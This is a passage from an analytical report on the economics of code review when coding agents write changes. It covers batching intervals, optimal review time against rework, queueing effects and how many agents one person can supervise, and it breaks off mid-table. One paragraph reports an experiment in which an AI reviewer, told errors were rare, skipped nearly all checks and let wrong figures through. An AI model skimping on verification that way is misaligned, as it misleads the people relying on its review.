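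The first part falls as T grows and the second rises. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which is where cs ÷ T² = hλ(1 + λr) ÷ 2. Solving for T gives the best interval:

T* = √(2cs ÷ (hλ(1 + λr)))

If the reviewer's hour is worth $100 and an hour's wait costs $5 per change, the best interval between review sessions is √3 hours, or about 1.7. Switching and waiting then cost about $14 an hour each. Quadrupling the time lost per switch, from 15 minutes to an hour, only doubles the best interval, to about 3.5 hours. An interval twice or half as long as the best one raises the total cost by just 25% (own calculation).

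Apart from the factor 1 + λr, this is the economic order quantity, a formula Ford Harris published in 1913 for how much stock to order at a time. The fixed cost of each visit to the review queue corresponds to the fixed cost of placing an order, and the cost of each change's time in the queue corresponds to the cost of storing an item until it is sold. The extra factor accounts for the time changes spend waiting while the reviewer works on the ones ahead of them.

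The formula finds the best fixed interval, but the reviewer would do better to stay at each visit until the list is empty. With random arrivals, more than a quarter of visits at 1.7-hour intervals would run over. On a fixed schedule, she also leaves while new changes are waiting, although she could review them without switching again. Queueing theory models staying until the list is empty as a queue with a set-up time, in which the server loses time whenever it starts up after a pause.

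Suppose she goes to the queue as soon as a change arrives and stays until none are left. The average wait falls from 87 minutes to about 33, and switching takes 7 minutes an hour instead of 9. The total cost falls from $29 an hour to about $17. If she waits until two changes are open before starting, it falls to about $14 (own calculation, assuming random arrivals, reviews of exactly 20 minutes, and all of the switching time before the first review). So the 70-minute overload came from leaving after every change, not from starting promptly. In practice she may need to wait for a natural break in her own work, because stopping in the middle of a difficult function makes s larger.

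The formula is also misleading when changes are rare. If the five developers described earlier divide their 9 daily changes equally, each gets 1.8 a day. With the same costs and half-hour reviews, T* is 6.3 hours, but a developer would find only 1.4 changes per visit. Reviewing each change as it arrives takes a developer 27 minutes of switching a day, worth $45. One visit a day costs up to $25 in switching and $40 in waiting. As a rule, the fixed interval is cheaper for a lightly loaded reviewer only if more than two changes arrive during T*. At T* waiting costs as much as switching, so each visit costs as much as two switches, while immediate review costs one switch per change (own calculation).

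### The dispute over immediate and batched review

In *Why Pull Requests Should Be Reviewed the Moment They're Submitted*, the blogger ainoya wants reviews to start within 10 to 30 minutes. Authors forget why they made each decision, so ainoya thinks every hour of delay makes the reviewer's comments harder to act on. Switching to the review takes the reviewer the same effort whether the change has waited ten minutes or a day. Late comments also force a choice between laborious rework and ignoring the problem. Any two open changes can conflict, so reducing the number of open changes from 18 to 9 reduces the number of pairs that could conflict from 153 to 36 (own calculation).

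Alexriosme and Osmani worry about the reviewer instead. Alexriosme advises turning notifications off and letting results collect until the reviewer finishes a piece of her own work, because an agent can wait indefinitely. Osmani would let a little work accumulate and then process it in a batch.

Much of this disagreement comes down to different values of h and s. For the reviewer with 2 changes an hour, the formula gives these intervals (own calculation):

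| Switching cost | h = $1 | h = $5 | h = $50 | Shortest sustainable interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.2 hours | 1 hour | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 3.9 hours | 1.7 hours | 33 minutes (too short) | 45 minutes |
| 1 hour | 7.7 hours | 3.5 hours | 1.1 hours (too short) | 3 hours |

Ainoya considers a switching cost close to zero realistic with modern tools and assumes that authors forget quickly. Ainoya's case for immediate review therefore falls near the top right of the table, where the interval is 19 minutes. Alexriosme assumes that resuming a task takes 10 to 15 minutes and that waiting does almost no harm, which leads to about two visits a day. Both cite Parnin and Rugaber, ainoya for what the author forgets and alexriosme for what the reviewer loses by switching. Parnin and Rugaber's study doesn't support either use very well, because it didn't compare edit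 lags after short and long breaks and didn't look at reviews.

Ainoya's simulation also rests on assumed values. It assumes that an author needs 30 × (1 − e^(−w/τ)) minutes to recover the context of a change, where w is the wait and τ determines how fast the author forgets. With τ at one hour, the author needs 19 minutes after waiting an hour, 29 after four hours and 30 after eight. Forgetting therefore costs $50 per hour of waiting at first, if the author's time is also worth $100 an hour, but almost nothing later. If a reviewer can't start within the first hour or two, the author's forgetting gives them little reason to hurry after that.

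The result then depends on how many authors have to return to their code, because an author whose change passes without comment has nothing to recover. Suppose the reviewer with 2 changes an hour chooses between visiting the queue every hour and visiting it every eight working hours. If every author has to return, switching and recovery cost $81 an hour with hourly visits and $103 with eight-hourly visits. If only one in five has to return, the costs are $36 and $23. The two schedules break even when about half of the changes require the author to return (own calculation, with ainoya's curve and τ at one hour). In the company studied by He and colleagues, the share of changes that drew a written comment from a human reviewer had fallen to 21% by 2026, which on this count alone favours batching.

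When a reviewer handles changes in a daily batch, the changes still arrive as they did before. Each one has to wait for the reviewer's next visit to the queue, but the reviewer switches tasks less often and so has more capacity. In one argument for speed, ainoya mistakenly treats the daily batch as a burst of arrivals, which would lengthen the queue according to Kingman's formula.

Forgetting is only one part of h, and often not the largest. *Queueing theory for the working software engineer* describes a product team whose two-week feature needs several rounds of help from an infrastructure team. If each 15-minute review waits two weeks to enter the infrastructure team's next plan, the feature can't get done. In that case h includes the whole team's stalled work, so the reviewer should accept the switching. But leaving a change that nobody else depends on until the afternoon may do almost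 no harm. Reviewers who can tell which changes are urgent can review those at once and batch the rest. The same article describes teams that have one member take the interruptions while the others work on larger tasks, so that only one person has to switch.

### When the author is an agent

A coding agent can keep its task and history on file while it waits for review, and its idle time costs little, so two of the usual reasons to review quickly nearly disappear. This lowers h, which calls for longer intervals between review sessions. But agents also send more changes, which calls for shorter intervals.

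Suppose a reviewer received one change every two hours before her team adopted agents and now receives two an hour. With h at $5, the best interval falls from 4.1 hours to 1.7. If h also drops to a quarter of that, because most of the authors no longer mind waiting, the best interval is 3.5 hours (own calculation, assuming a 15-minute switch and 20-minute reviews throughout). She now finds about seven changes at each visit instead of two, so batching matters more to her even though the interval has hardly changed.

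People can still forget what they asked an agent to do. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly run several agents at once. One said that after concentrating on one window, they couldn't remember, or even find, what they had asked for in another. Ainoya suspects that people forget agent-written changes sooner because they never understood them as well, and halves τ in the simulation to reflect this, but has no measurements to support it.

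If that guess is right, prompt review may come too late to help, because an agent can work for nearly an hour before it submits anything. With τ at 30 minutes, a person who turns to something else during an hour-long session will need 26 of the maximum 30 minutes to recover the context by the time the change reaches the queue. Even an instant review would save only the other 4 minutes. After a five-minute session, it would save up to 25 minutes (own calculation). Quick review therefore protects memory mainly after short tasks. After long ones, it helps more to write down what the agent was supposed to do, as half of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed did in log files.

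The person who directed the agent often reviews its work too, and forgetting what she asked for makes each review longer. If the reviewer with 2 changes an hour needs 5 extra minutes per change to recall her request, reviewing takes 50 minutes of each hour instead of 40. Her shortest sustainable interval between visits to the queue then doubles from 45 minutes to 90 (own calculation). A good log could save most of those 5 minutes on every review, whereas visiting the queue less often would only reduce switching time.

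Conflicts between changes may also push h back up, because a change can go stale while it waits for review even when the delay doesn't affect the agent. One of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues found that reconciling overlapping work in the same repository took longer than doing the tasks one after another would have.

It is unclear how much more people switch once they use AI. In activity logs analysed in *Evolving with AI* (2026), context switches rose by about 6.4 a month among AI users and fell by about 7.6 among non-users. Yet 53% of the developers surveyed for the same paper had noticed no change, and 21% thought they switched less. The counts don't show how much time was lost to each switch, but their mismatch with the survey suggests that teams should check their logs before trusting developers' impressions of how often they switch.

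## How long to spend on each change when missed errors come back

The calculations so far have treated the review time r as given. But a reviewer can stop after five minutes or carry on for two hours, and the errors she misses come back later as rework, often to the same team. Bartolucci and Vivo built their model around this trade-off. In their model, the human time a change takes is its review time plus any later rework, and longer reviews make rework less likely.

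### The review time that costs least

In the model, the chance that an error gets past the reviewer falls with review time:

p(r) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−κr)

p₀ is the chance that a change approved unread contains an error that will cause rework, and p∞ is the chance that remains however long the reviewer reads. κ measures how quickly she finds errors. If κ is 2 per hour, she needs half an hour on average to find an error that reading can reveal, and every 21 minutes of reading halves the chance that such an error is still there.

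If a missed error causes R hours of rework on average, the expected human time per change is

r + p(r) × R

Another minute of review is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected rework. The rework saved per minute of review is κ(p₀ − p∞)R × e^(−κr), which shrinks as r grows. Setting it equal to 1 and solving for r gives the best review time (own calculation):

r* = (1 ÷ κ) × ln(κ(p₀ − p∞)R)

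Suppose κ is 2 per hour, half of all changes contain an error, enough reading would find every error, and a missed error takes 5 hours to fix. The best review time is then ln(5) ÷ 2, or about 0.8 hours (own calculation, as is the whole table).

| Review time | Changes with a missed error | Expected rework per change | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 150 min | 150 min |
| 15 min | 30% | 91 min | 106 min |
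| 30 min | 18% | 55 min | 85 min |
| 48 min | 10% | 30 min | 78 min |
| 60 min | 7% | 20 min | 80 min |
| 90 min | 2% | 7 min | 97 min |

The best review time is 48 minutes, but any review time from 40 to 60 minutes adds at most two minutes to the total time per change. If another 5% of changes contained an error that reading cannot reveal, this would add an average of 15 minutes of rework per change but would not alter the best review time.

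The model doesn't include the time needed to correct errors that the reviewer finds. If a person needs an hour for each correction, catching an error saves 4 hours instead of 5, and the best review time falls to 42 minutes (own calculation). If a coding agent makes the correction, the difference is smaller.

When κ(p₀ − p∞)R is 1 or less, the best review time is zero. In the example, this happens when 10% or fewer of the changes contain an error. This result includes only human time. If a missed error also causes an outage as harmful as losing 45 hours of work, R in effect rises from 5 hours to 50, and the best review time rises from 48 minutes to almost two hours (own calculation).

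### Better agents and better reviewers

In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) derives the same logarithmic rule from the theory of searching for hidden objects, and points out that, as long as review is worthwhile at all, the share of changes that go through with an error doesn't depend on how good the AI is. In the formula above, that share is 1 ÷ (κR) at the best review time, or 10% in the example. If agents improve until only a quarter of their changes contain an error, the best review time falls from 48 minutes to 27 and the total from 78 minutes to 57, but 10% of changes still go through with an error, so the team's whole gain is saved time (own calculation).

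Making errors easier to find reduces the total time and lets fewer errors through. If clearer changes or a more expert reviewer double κ to 4 per hour, the best review time is 35 minutes, the total falls to 50 minutes, and 5% of changes go through with an error (own calculation).

Reviewers have to guess how often the agent errs, and Lijo shows that trusting it too much wastes more time than trusting it too little. If a reviewer believes the error rate is a third of the true rate, she reads each change for 33 minutes less than she should, so she would look more efficient if only review time were measured. But she misses three times as many errors, and the total time rises by 27 minutes. If she believes the error rate is three times the true rate, she reads for 33 minutes too long, but the total time rises by only 13 minutes (own calculation).

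Stopping review safely therefore requires evidence about the agent's error rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 10% of an agent's changes contain an error, a team would have to check 29 changes thoroughly and find no errors (own calculation, by Lijo's method). For a threshold of 0.85%, which Lijo calculates for an error that takes ten hours to unwind, the team would have to check 352 changes and find no errors.

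### What older studies found about reading pace

Studies from before coding agents support the idea that slower reading finds more errors. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) whose developers followed a training method called the Personal Software Process. Review pace affected the share of defects that developers removed, even after allowing for differences in their ability. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or slower found more than half of the defects. If reviewers could have found the rest by reading longer, κ = 2 would fit a change of about 70 lines, because a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would finish it in 21 minutes and find half of its errors (own calculation).

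In a 2006 study reported in CM Crossroads, Smart Bear analyzed 2,500 reviews by 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. The company, which sold the review tool, put the upper limit for useful reading at 400 to 500 lines an hour and concluded that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code. According to the blogger Conley, the defect counts came from a random sample of 300 reviews and included any code change that would not have happened without the review. So slower reviewers may have suggested more improvements without finding more bugs.

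The Cisco study also found that reviewers should stop after 60 to 90 minutes, because concentration drops. Bartolucci and Vivo's curve has no such limit. On their curve, reviewers find errors more slowly over time only because fewer errors remain, whereas a tired reviewer also finds the remaining errors more slowly. When the formula gives a review time of two hours, the reviewer may need two sittings, which adds switching time and some rereading.

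Thorough reading can take a lot of time, as in formal inspections, where several people prepare separately and then go through the code together. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020) describes an IBM system in which inspection found 82% of the defects discovered. The University of Washington lecture slide *Inspection rate* puts the effort at up to 40 person-hours for 500 statements. At that rate, the five developers described earlier, who together have five hours a day for reviewing, could inspect about one 60-statement change a day (own calculation).

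Even a quicker form of review can save as much time as it takes. *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), which also used data from Personal Software Process courses, found that developers who reviewed their own work improved its quality and later recovered the time they had spent reviewing. The model predicts this result when reviews are too short to begin with.

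Evidence from large projects is harder to interpret. *Investigating Code Review Practices in Defective Files* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2015) compared defective and clean files in Qt, a software toolkit. Reviewers had gone faster through the files that later turned out to have defects, according to the summary in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021). *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. The reviews that caught one tended to take longer. But the study measured the time from the start of the review until the change was merged or abandoned, and finding a defect lengthens that period because the code's author has to fix it.

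Paul and colleagues' results are more informative about p∞, because reviewers missed some kinds of defect far more often than others. Reviewers caught 71 of the 75 cases in which a program failed to release a resource properly, but only 9 of the 81 in which it failed to check its input. They missed all 13 cases in which it did not adequately check whether data was authentic. The researchers gathered caught and missed defects separately, so these shares are not natural detection rates. Still, finding the defects that reviewers tended to miss required running the code or understanding much more of it than the few lines on the screen, so spending more minutes on the same lines may do little to reveal them.

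Lijo tested the curve in 2026, though with an AI model as the reviewer and short financial briefs instead of code. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything. It caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A curve with diminishing returns fitted these results better than a straight line. But when the reviewer chose its own effort, it almost always checked everything or nothing instead of adjusting gradually as in the formula. It missed no errors when told the true error rate of 30%, but when told the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

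### Switching costs and busy queues

Switching time has two opposite effects on the best review time. One favours longer review, because each returned error interrupts someone and so takes R + s to handle instead of R. When R is 5 hours and a switch takes 15 minutes, this raises the best review time by less than two minutes. The effect matters more when errors are quick to fix. When R is one hour, the formula gives a best review time of zero without switching time and about seven minutes with it (own calculation).

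Switching also takes up reviewers' time, which makes the queue busier. In a busy queue, each extra minute of review holds up more changes, which favours shorter review. Suppose a team has 10 hours a day for reviewing, needs 7, and loses 2 to switching. Its spare time falls from 3 hours to 1. By Bartolucci and Vivo's formula, each extra minute of review then adds about eleven times as much waiting to the queue (own calculation, assuming the time spent on each change stays the same).

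How much delays should shorten reviews depends on who does the rework. Suppose delays double the cost of each review minute, and someone outside the queue deals with missed errors. The best review time in the example then falls from 48 minutes to 27, and the share of changes that go through with an error rises from 10% to 20%. If the reviewers do the rework themselves, it also delays the queue, so the cost of each rework minute doubles too and the best review time stays at 48 minutes (own calculation).

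Rework also makes the workload uneven, which lengthens waits, as earlier calculations showed. A team that does its own rework and wants the shortest average wait should therefore review each change for longer than r*, which is 48 minutes. The best review time falls as the queue gets busier, from 77 minutes in a nearly empty queue to 52 minutes at 92% utilisation, and it approaches 48 minutes as utilisation approaches 1 (own calculation, with random arrivals and rework of exactly 5 hours straight after the review).

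A returned error may also produce another change that needs review, even if an agent writes the fix. Queueing theorists call this feedback, and Bartolucci and Vivo trace its study to Lajos Takács in 1963. If a share p of all approved changes, including fixes, comes back, the arrival rate rises from λ to λ ÷ (1 − p). The five developers, who receive 9 new changes a day and can review 10, reach full capacity when 10% come back. With 5% coming back, each pass through review takes 1.9 days instead of 1 (own calculation, using the simplest queue). A team this busy can't judge a faster way of reviewing only by the minutes it saves on the first pass, because missed errors add to the queue.

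### How AI can save time and lengthen the queue

Bartolucci and Vivo use the term "variance wedge" for cases where AI reduces the average human time per task but increases the wait. In their example, a task takes an hour on average by hand, with little variation (c² = 0.10). With AI, a person reviews the draft for half an hour, and 15% of drafts come back for rework, which takes 2 hours 20 minutes on average. The mean human time per task falls to 0.85 hours, but c² rises to 1.25.

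They compare the two using the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, which takes uneven task times into account. For a team that can supply one hour of human work per hour, the average waits are (own calculation):

| Tasks arriving per hour | Wait by hand | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33 min | 42 min |
| 0.7 | 77 min | 84 min |
| 0.76 | 105 min | 105 min |
| 0.9 | 297 min | 187 min |
| 0.95 | 627 min | 241 min |
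| 1.0 | Grows without limit | 325 min |

Below about 0.76 tasks an hour, the team has enough spare time that saving 9 minutes per task doesn't shorten the queue much, while an occasional long repair delays every task behind it. Above that rate, the team working by hand is so close to full capacity that saving 9 minutes per task shortens the queue more than the occasional long repairs lengthen it.

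Bartolucci and Vivo turn this into a test that a team can apply to its own records. AI shortens the wait if

(1 + c²_AI) ÷ (1 + c²_hand) < (τ_hand ÷ τ_AI)² × (1 − ρ_AI) ÷ (1 − ρ_hand)

where τ is the mean human time per task and ρ is utilisation. At 0.5 tasks an hour, their AI route would have to keep its c² below 0.75 to shorten the wait. At 0.8, it could go up to 1.44 (own calculation).

The wedge is small in this example. It adds at most about 10 minutes to the wait, and the work itself takes 9 minutes less with AI. From its arrival to the end of all work on it, including rework, a task takes at most about a minute longer with AI than without it (own calculation).

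The wait also depends on when the rework happens. The model treats a review and any resulting rework as one uninterrupted job, but missed errors in software often surface days later. If they return at random times as separate jobs and join the end of the queue, the wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is 33 minutes with AI, the same as by hand. If the team treats every returned error as urgent and puts it ahead of new work, new tasks wait 40 minutes, and most of the wedge between AI and hand work reappears (own calculation).

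The assumption of a single server matters even more. Bartolucci and Vivo treat the team as one worker, so each long repair holds up every other task. If five people take tasks from a shared list, a repair occupies one of them and the other four keep working. When working by hand would keep the five busy half the time, the average wait is 1.7 minutes by hand and 1.5 minutes with AI, so the wedge disappears (own calculation, using a standard approximation for several servers). They suggest applying the model to the scarcest group of reviewers, such as a few senior experts, but it fits best when that group is a single person.

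The comparison also assumes that work done by hand hardly ever comes back. If 5% of it needed the same kind of repair and the average stayed at one hour, the crossover would fall from 0.76 tasks an hour to 0.51 (own calculation). A fair test has to record rework for both the work done by hand and the work done by agents.

The example's numbers are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo consider c² for the AI route the hardest to measure because it depends on rare events. Suppose that instead of 15% of drafts needing a couple of hours' rework, 1% need 35 hours. The average time per task is still 0.85 hours, but at 0.7 tasks an hour the average wait rises from 1.4 hours to 11. A team that logged 100 tasks would have a 37% chance of seeing none of these repairs (own calculation), in which case it would conclude that AI had made its work faster and more regular.

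### When AI can rescue an overloaded team

A team that receives more tasks than it can complete by hand first needs to reduce its average workload. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI can do this only if reviewing plus expected rework takes less human time than doing the task by hand:

r + p(r) × R < τ_hand

This condition doesn't depend on how fast the AI writes. In the earlier example with 5-hour repairs, each change takes a total of 78 minutes even with the best review time. If developers could write and check the same change by hand in an hour, agents would make the overload worse.

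AI also has to handle enough of the work. If λ tasks arrive per hour and the team can supply C hours of human time per hour, the share that goes through AI must exceed

(λτ_hand − C) ÷ (λ(τ_hand − τ_AI))

With the example figures and 1.1 tasks arriving an hour, the team has to send more than 61% of tasks through AI to keep up. Sending all of them lowers utilisation to 94%, but tasks still wait almost 14 hours on average. At 1.18 tasks an hour or more, the team can't keep up even if it sends every task through AI (own calculation).

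The condition can seem to hold when the team has only moved the work elsewhere. In the earlier example, if a reviewer spends 30 minutes on each change and another department repairs the errors she misses, each change takes 30 minutes of her team's time but 85 minutes of the company's.

In the model, when a team that is not overloaded gives AI a larger share of the work, the wait either always rises or always falls, so the team does best to use AI for everything or for nothing. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) likewise finds that a small change in the ability of a worker or an AI can make the worker switch from doing a task alone to delegating it, with or without checking the result.

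The all-or-nothing result holds only if tasks are alike. Suppose the 0.85-hour average for AI comes from equal numbers of routine tasks that take 0.3 hours and unusual ones that take 1.4, and each kind takes an hour by hand. If the team uses AI only for the routine tasks, its average falls to 0.65 hours (own calculation). Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that partial use becomes worthwhile once tasks differ. Most codebases contain both kinds of work, so sorting changes this way is likely to help more than choosing one rule for all of them.

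### Which changes go unread

Reviewers don't spend the same time on every change. In another part of the model, they glance at each one and estimate the probability π that it contains an error. An hour of reviewing costs θ, which stands for the extra waiting it imposes on the rest of the queue. An error that gets through causes an expected loss K, which may include repairs, harm to customers and legal costs. The reviewer chooses r to minimise

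θr + Kπ × e^(−κr)

Reading a change initially reduces losses at a rate of κKπ per hour, and each hour costs θ. The reviewer should therefore read a change only if π is above the threshold θ ÷ (κK). For those changes, the best review time is ln(κKπ ÷ θ) ÷ κ, which is when the remaining risk has fallen to the threshold. A busier queue raises θ, which raises the threshold.

In Bartolucci and Vivo's example, the risk threshold for review rises from 0.106 to 0.329 when risky changes become more common. In both cases, κ and K are 2 and 0.75 changes arrive per hour. Riskier changes take more review and rework, so the queue gets busier, θ rises from 0.426 to 1.316, and the average wait rises from 0.75 hours to 1.76. A change with a 30% risk of error gets 31 minutes of review in the first case and none in the second (own calculation).

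The effect on the whole workload is less obvious.

| | Fewer risky changes | More risky changes |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk of an error before review | 40% | 69% |
| Threshold for reading | 10.6% | 32.9% |
| Changes that go unread | 25% | 10% |
| Average review time | 32 min | 21 min |
| Changes that go through with an error | 9% | 32% |

The thresholds come from the paper, and we calculated the other figures from its assumptions. Fewer changes go unread, even though the threshold has tripled, because so few changes now look safe. Most of the damage comes from changes that reviewers open but stop reading too early. A team that tracked only the share of unread changes would think its reviewing had improved.

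The rule leaves out part of the loss from a missed error. In the model, rework goes back to the same team and takes an average of 1.5 hours per error, but the loss K stays the same however busy the queue gets. A reviewer who also counted the delay caused by rework would use K + θR in place of K. At the paper's two values of θ, her thresholds would be 8% and 17% instead of 11% and 33%. Her threshold would never exceed one third, no matter how busy the queue became, whereas under the paper's rule a busy enough queue leads reviewers to read nothing (own calculation).

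That extreme case can sustain itself. θ depends on how busy the queue is, which depends on how much reviewers read, which depends on θ. Bartolucci and Vivo note that more than one value of θ can satisfy this loop, and they report the lowest. With more risky changes, their example has a second solution in which nobody reads anything, 69% of changes go through with an error, and the average wait is 4.6 hours instead of 1.8. Rework keeps the team so busy that each reviewer still sees no time for reading. This second solution disappears if reviewers count the delay from rework (own calculation). A team in this position could escape by reading more, but each reviewer would have to slow down while the queue was at its longest.

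In an older study of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reviewers with more requests waiting missed bugs more often, even after allowing for the size of the change and the reviewer's experience. The study, *Investigating Code Review Quality* by Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, covered 28,127 reviews of changes made in 2013. The researchers traced later fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faulty lines, and concluded that 54% of reviews had missed a bug. That share is probably too high, because they also counted requests for new features as bugs. Doubling a reviewer's queue went with a rise of only about one percentage point in the share of reviews that missed a bug across Mozilla, and about three for Firefox on Android (own calculation from their regression). This fits the model's prediction that busy reviewers read less carefully, but the rise is far smaller than the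 jump from 9% to 32% in the example from the model's paper.

A fixed threshold can also be exploited. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that in security review, an attacker who learns which changes receive little attention can make a harmful one look just safe enough. They suggest checking some low-risk changes at random. Giving a half-hour review to 5% of the unread changes in their first example would add less than half a minute to the average review time (own calculation). The team would also learn how often its "safe" changes contain errors.

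## How many agents one person can keep busy

In the earlier calculations, changes reach the queue at a rate that doesn't depend on how busy the reviewers are. When one developer directs several coding agents, the rate does depend on how busy she is, because an agent waiting for her reply sends nothing more. Her queue can never be longer than the number of agents she runs, so overload leaves her with idle agents instead of a growing backlog.

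### A closed loop

Suppose an agent runs for a time a, then stops and needs a reply that takes the person a time r. The reply may answer a question, correct the agent's course or approve its work, so r includes any reviewing she does before the agent goes on. If she always replies at once, each cycle lasts a + r and occupies her for r of it. N agents then take up N × r ÷ (a + r) of her time. That share is her utilisation, ρ, and solving for N gives

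N = ρ(a + r) ÷ r

In an example from Josh Moody's 2026 calculator, an agent runs for 9 minutes and a reply takes 1 minute. At 80% utilisation, the formula gives 0.8 × 10 ÷ 1 = 8 agents. The one-minute reply suits someone who only tends agents. If she also wrote code between replies and lost the 15 minutes per switch assumed earlier, r would be 16 minutes and the formula would give 1.25 agents (own calculation).

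The formula also assumes that no two agents ever need her at the same time. The same conflict arose in factories where one worker tended several automatic machines. A machine that stopped while the worker was repairing another stood idle. Engineers called this loss machine interference, and in 1947 the Swedish engineer Conny Palm calculated its size for machines that stop at random.

His method carries over directly. While k of the N agents are stopped, the others stop at a combined rate of (N − k) ÷ a, and the person completes replies at a rate of 1 ÷ r. In the long run the number of stopped agents rises from k to k + 1 as often as it falls back, so

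chance that k + 1 are stopped = chance that k are stopped × (N − k) × r ÷ a

The chances must add up to 1, which determines the chance that no agent is stopped and the person is free. With Moody's figures and 8 agents, that chance is 29%, so the person is busy 71% of the time, not 80%. The table gives other cases, calculated for this report with exponentially distributed running and reply times.

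| Agents | Utilisation if stops never coincide | Utilisation with random stops | Average wait for a reply to begin | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40% | 39% | 0.4 min | 3.5 |
| 8 | 80% | 71% | 1.3 min | 6.4 |
| 10 | 100% | 83% | 2.0 min | 7.5 |
| 12 | 100% | 92% | 3.1 min | 8.3 |
| 20 | 100% | Nearly 100% | 10.0 min | 9.0 |

Going from 10 agents to 20 adds only 1.5 running agents, and the rest of the new ones wait. With Moody's figures, 20 agents under one person produce ten times as much as a single agent. Many managers expect more, according to mempko's *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower*. They believe that ten engineers with 20 agents each can do the work of 200. This shortfall is the worst that happens while the number of agents stays fixed, because waiting agents cost little. But if a developer reacts to the waiting by starting fresh agents, the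 number is no longer fixed, and her backlog can grow without limit.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers have studied the same question under the name "fan-out", the number of robots one person can control at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measured how much of the user's attention each robot demands. In Moody's example that share is a tenth, which is another way of seeing that ten agents fill the person's time. In 2004 Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed the equation

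fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, and interaction time is how long the user needs to deal with it. Moody's figures give 9 ÷ 1 = 9 instead of 10 because the equation leaves out the robot receiving attention. Olsen and Wood estimated fan-out by giving users far more robots than they could handle and counting how many were active on average. The last row of the table is a small version of that experiment, with 20 agents and 9 at work.

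Activity and attention can overlap. A driver steers while the car moves, so the car's activity time is hardly longer than its interaction time, and one person can't drive two cars at once. Similarly, a developer who watches an agent's output scroll past can't attend to a second agent, no matter how long the first could have run alone.

It is easy to overestimate *a*, the time an agent works without intervention. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random, gave them random goals and timed how long they ran before getting stuck. These times were much longer than in actual use, where people redirected robots early when they saw trouble ahead and set short goals because they didn't trust the robots with long ones. The better measure was the time from one command until the robot stopped or received the next. For coding agents, likewise, *a* should be measured as the time between the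 developer's own interventions, rather than estimated from a product's limit of 59 minutes per session.

Olsen and Wood also doubted that interaction time stays the same as robots are added. They divided it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling what that robot was doing, working out what to do next, and giving the command. Choosing takes longer with more robots, and so does recalling if the robots' situations differ. They therefore expected a plateau, beyond which more robots add nothing and may reduce what the team gets done.

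### When every extra agent makes replies longer

Suppose a person with N agents takes r = 1 + ln N minutes to write each reply, where ln is the natural logarithm. A reply then takes 1 minute with one agent, 2.4 with four and 3.1 with eight. Output is N ÷ (a + r) replies per minute while the person has time to spare, and 1 ÷ r once she doesn't, where a is the number of minutes an agent runs before it needs a reply. If agents run for 9 minutes, output peaks at 0.38 replies per minute with five agents. With eight, it falls to 0.32, below the 0.35 she would manage with four (own calculation, ignoring randomness).

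When agents stop at random times, output changes less with the number of agents near the peak. It is highest at 6 agents, with 0.33 replies a minute, and any number from 5 to 8 comes within 4% of that (own calculation, with the same distributions as before). So she loses little output by running 8 agents, but she gains none over running 5 and has more to keep track of.

The logarithm is only a guess at how reply time grows with the number of agents. If each additional agent instead added half a minute to every reply, the best number would be 4, and running 8 would produce 36% less than running 4 (own calculation, ignoring randomness). The loss from running too many agents may therefore not be small.

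The best number rises when agents run longer or need less checking (own calculation, ignoring randomness).

| An agent runs for | Reply time | Best number of agents | Replies per minute | Agents running on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 min | 1 + ln N min | 3 | 0.48 | 1.4 |
| 9 min | 1 + ln N min | 5 | 0.38 | 3.4 |
| 9 min | Half of that | 7 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| 30 min | 1 + ln N min | 10 | 0.30 | 9.0 |
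| 60 min | 1 + ln N min | 17 | 0.26 | 15.7 |

When agents run longer, the person sends fewer replies a minute because she has more agents to keep track of, but each reply starts a longer stretch of work. The last column is therefore the better measure of output. Only the ratio of a to r affects the best number of agents, so halving every reply time or doubling the running time raises it to 7. But halving the reply times gives twice as many replies a minute as doubling the running time does.

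Halving the part of the reply time that grows with N raises output more than halving the fixed minute. With 9-minute runs, halving the growing part raises the best number of agents to 6 and output to 0.53 replies a minute, while halving the fixed minute leaves the best number at 5 and raises output to 0.45 (own calculation). Someone with several agents therefore gains more from a tool that shows where each one stands than from one that shortens the basic check by the same proportion.

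### Waiting that nobody notices

Later fan-out studies added waiting times to the estimate. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, distinguish three kinds of waiting time. A robot may perform badly while the operator is dealing with it, while it waits because the operator is busy elsewhere, or while the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. The closed loop already includes the first two, as r and as the wait in the first table, but assumes that the person notices every stop at once.

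If stops go unnoticed for an average of 3 minutes, output with 8 agents falls by 19% in Moody's example, even though the person's free time rises from 29% to 42% (own calculation, assuming random stops). She would seem to have time for more agents, but she actually needs an alert when one stops. Developers interviewed by Long and colleagues described this kind of loss. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that needed an immediate response.

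Long and colleagues then tested a remedy on 16 other developers. Their tool, ParallelPilot, plans which tasks can run side by side, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agents are waiting. Each developer had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tool and 20 minutes for six similar ones without it.

| Average per developer | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
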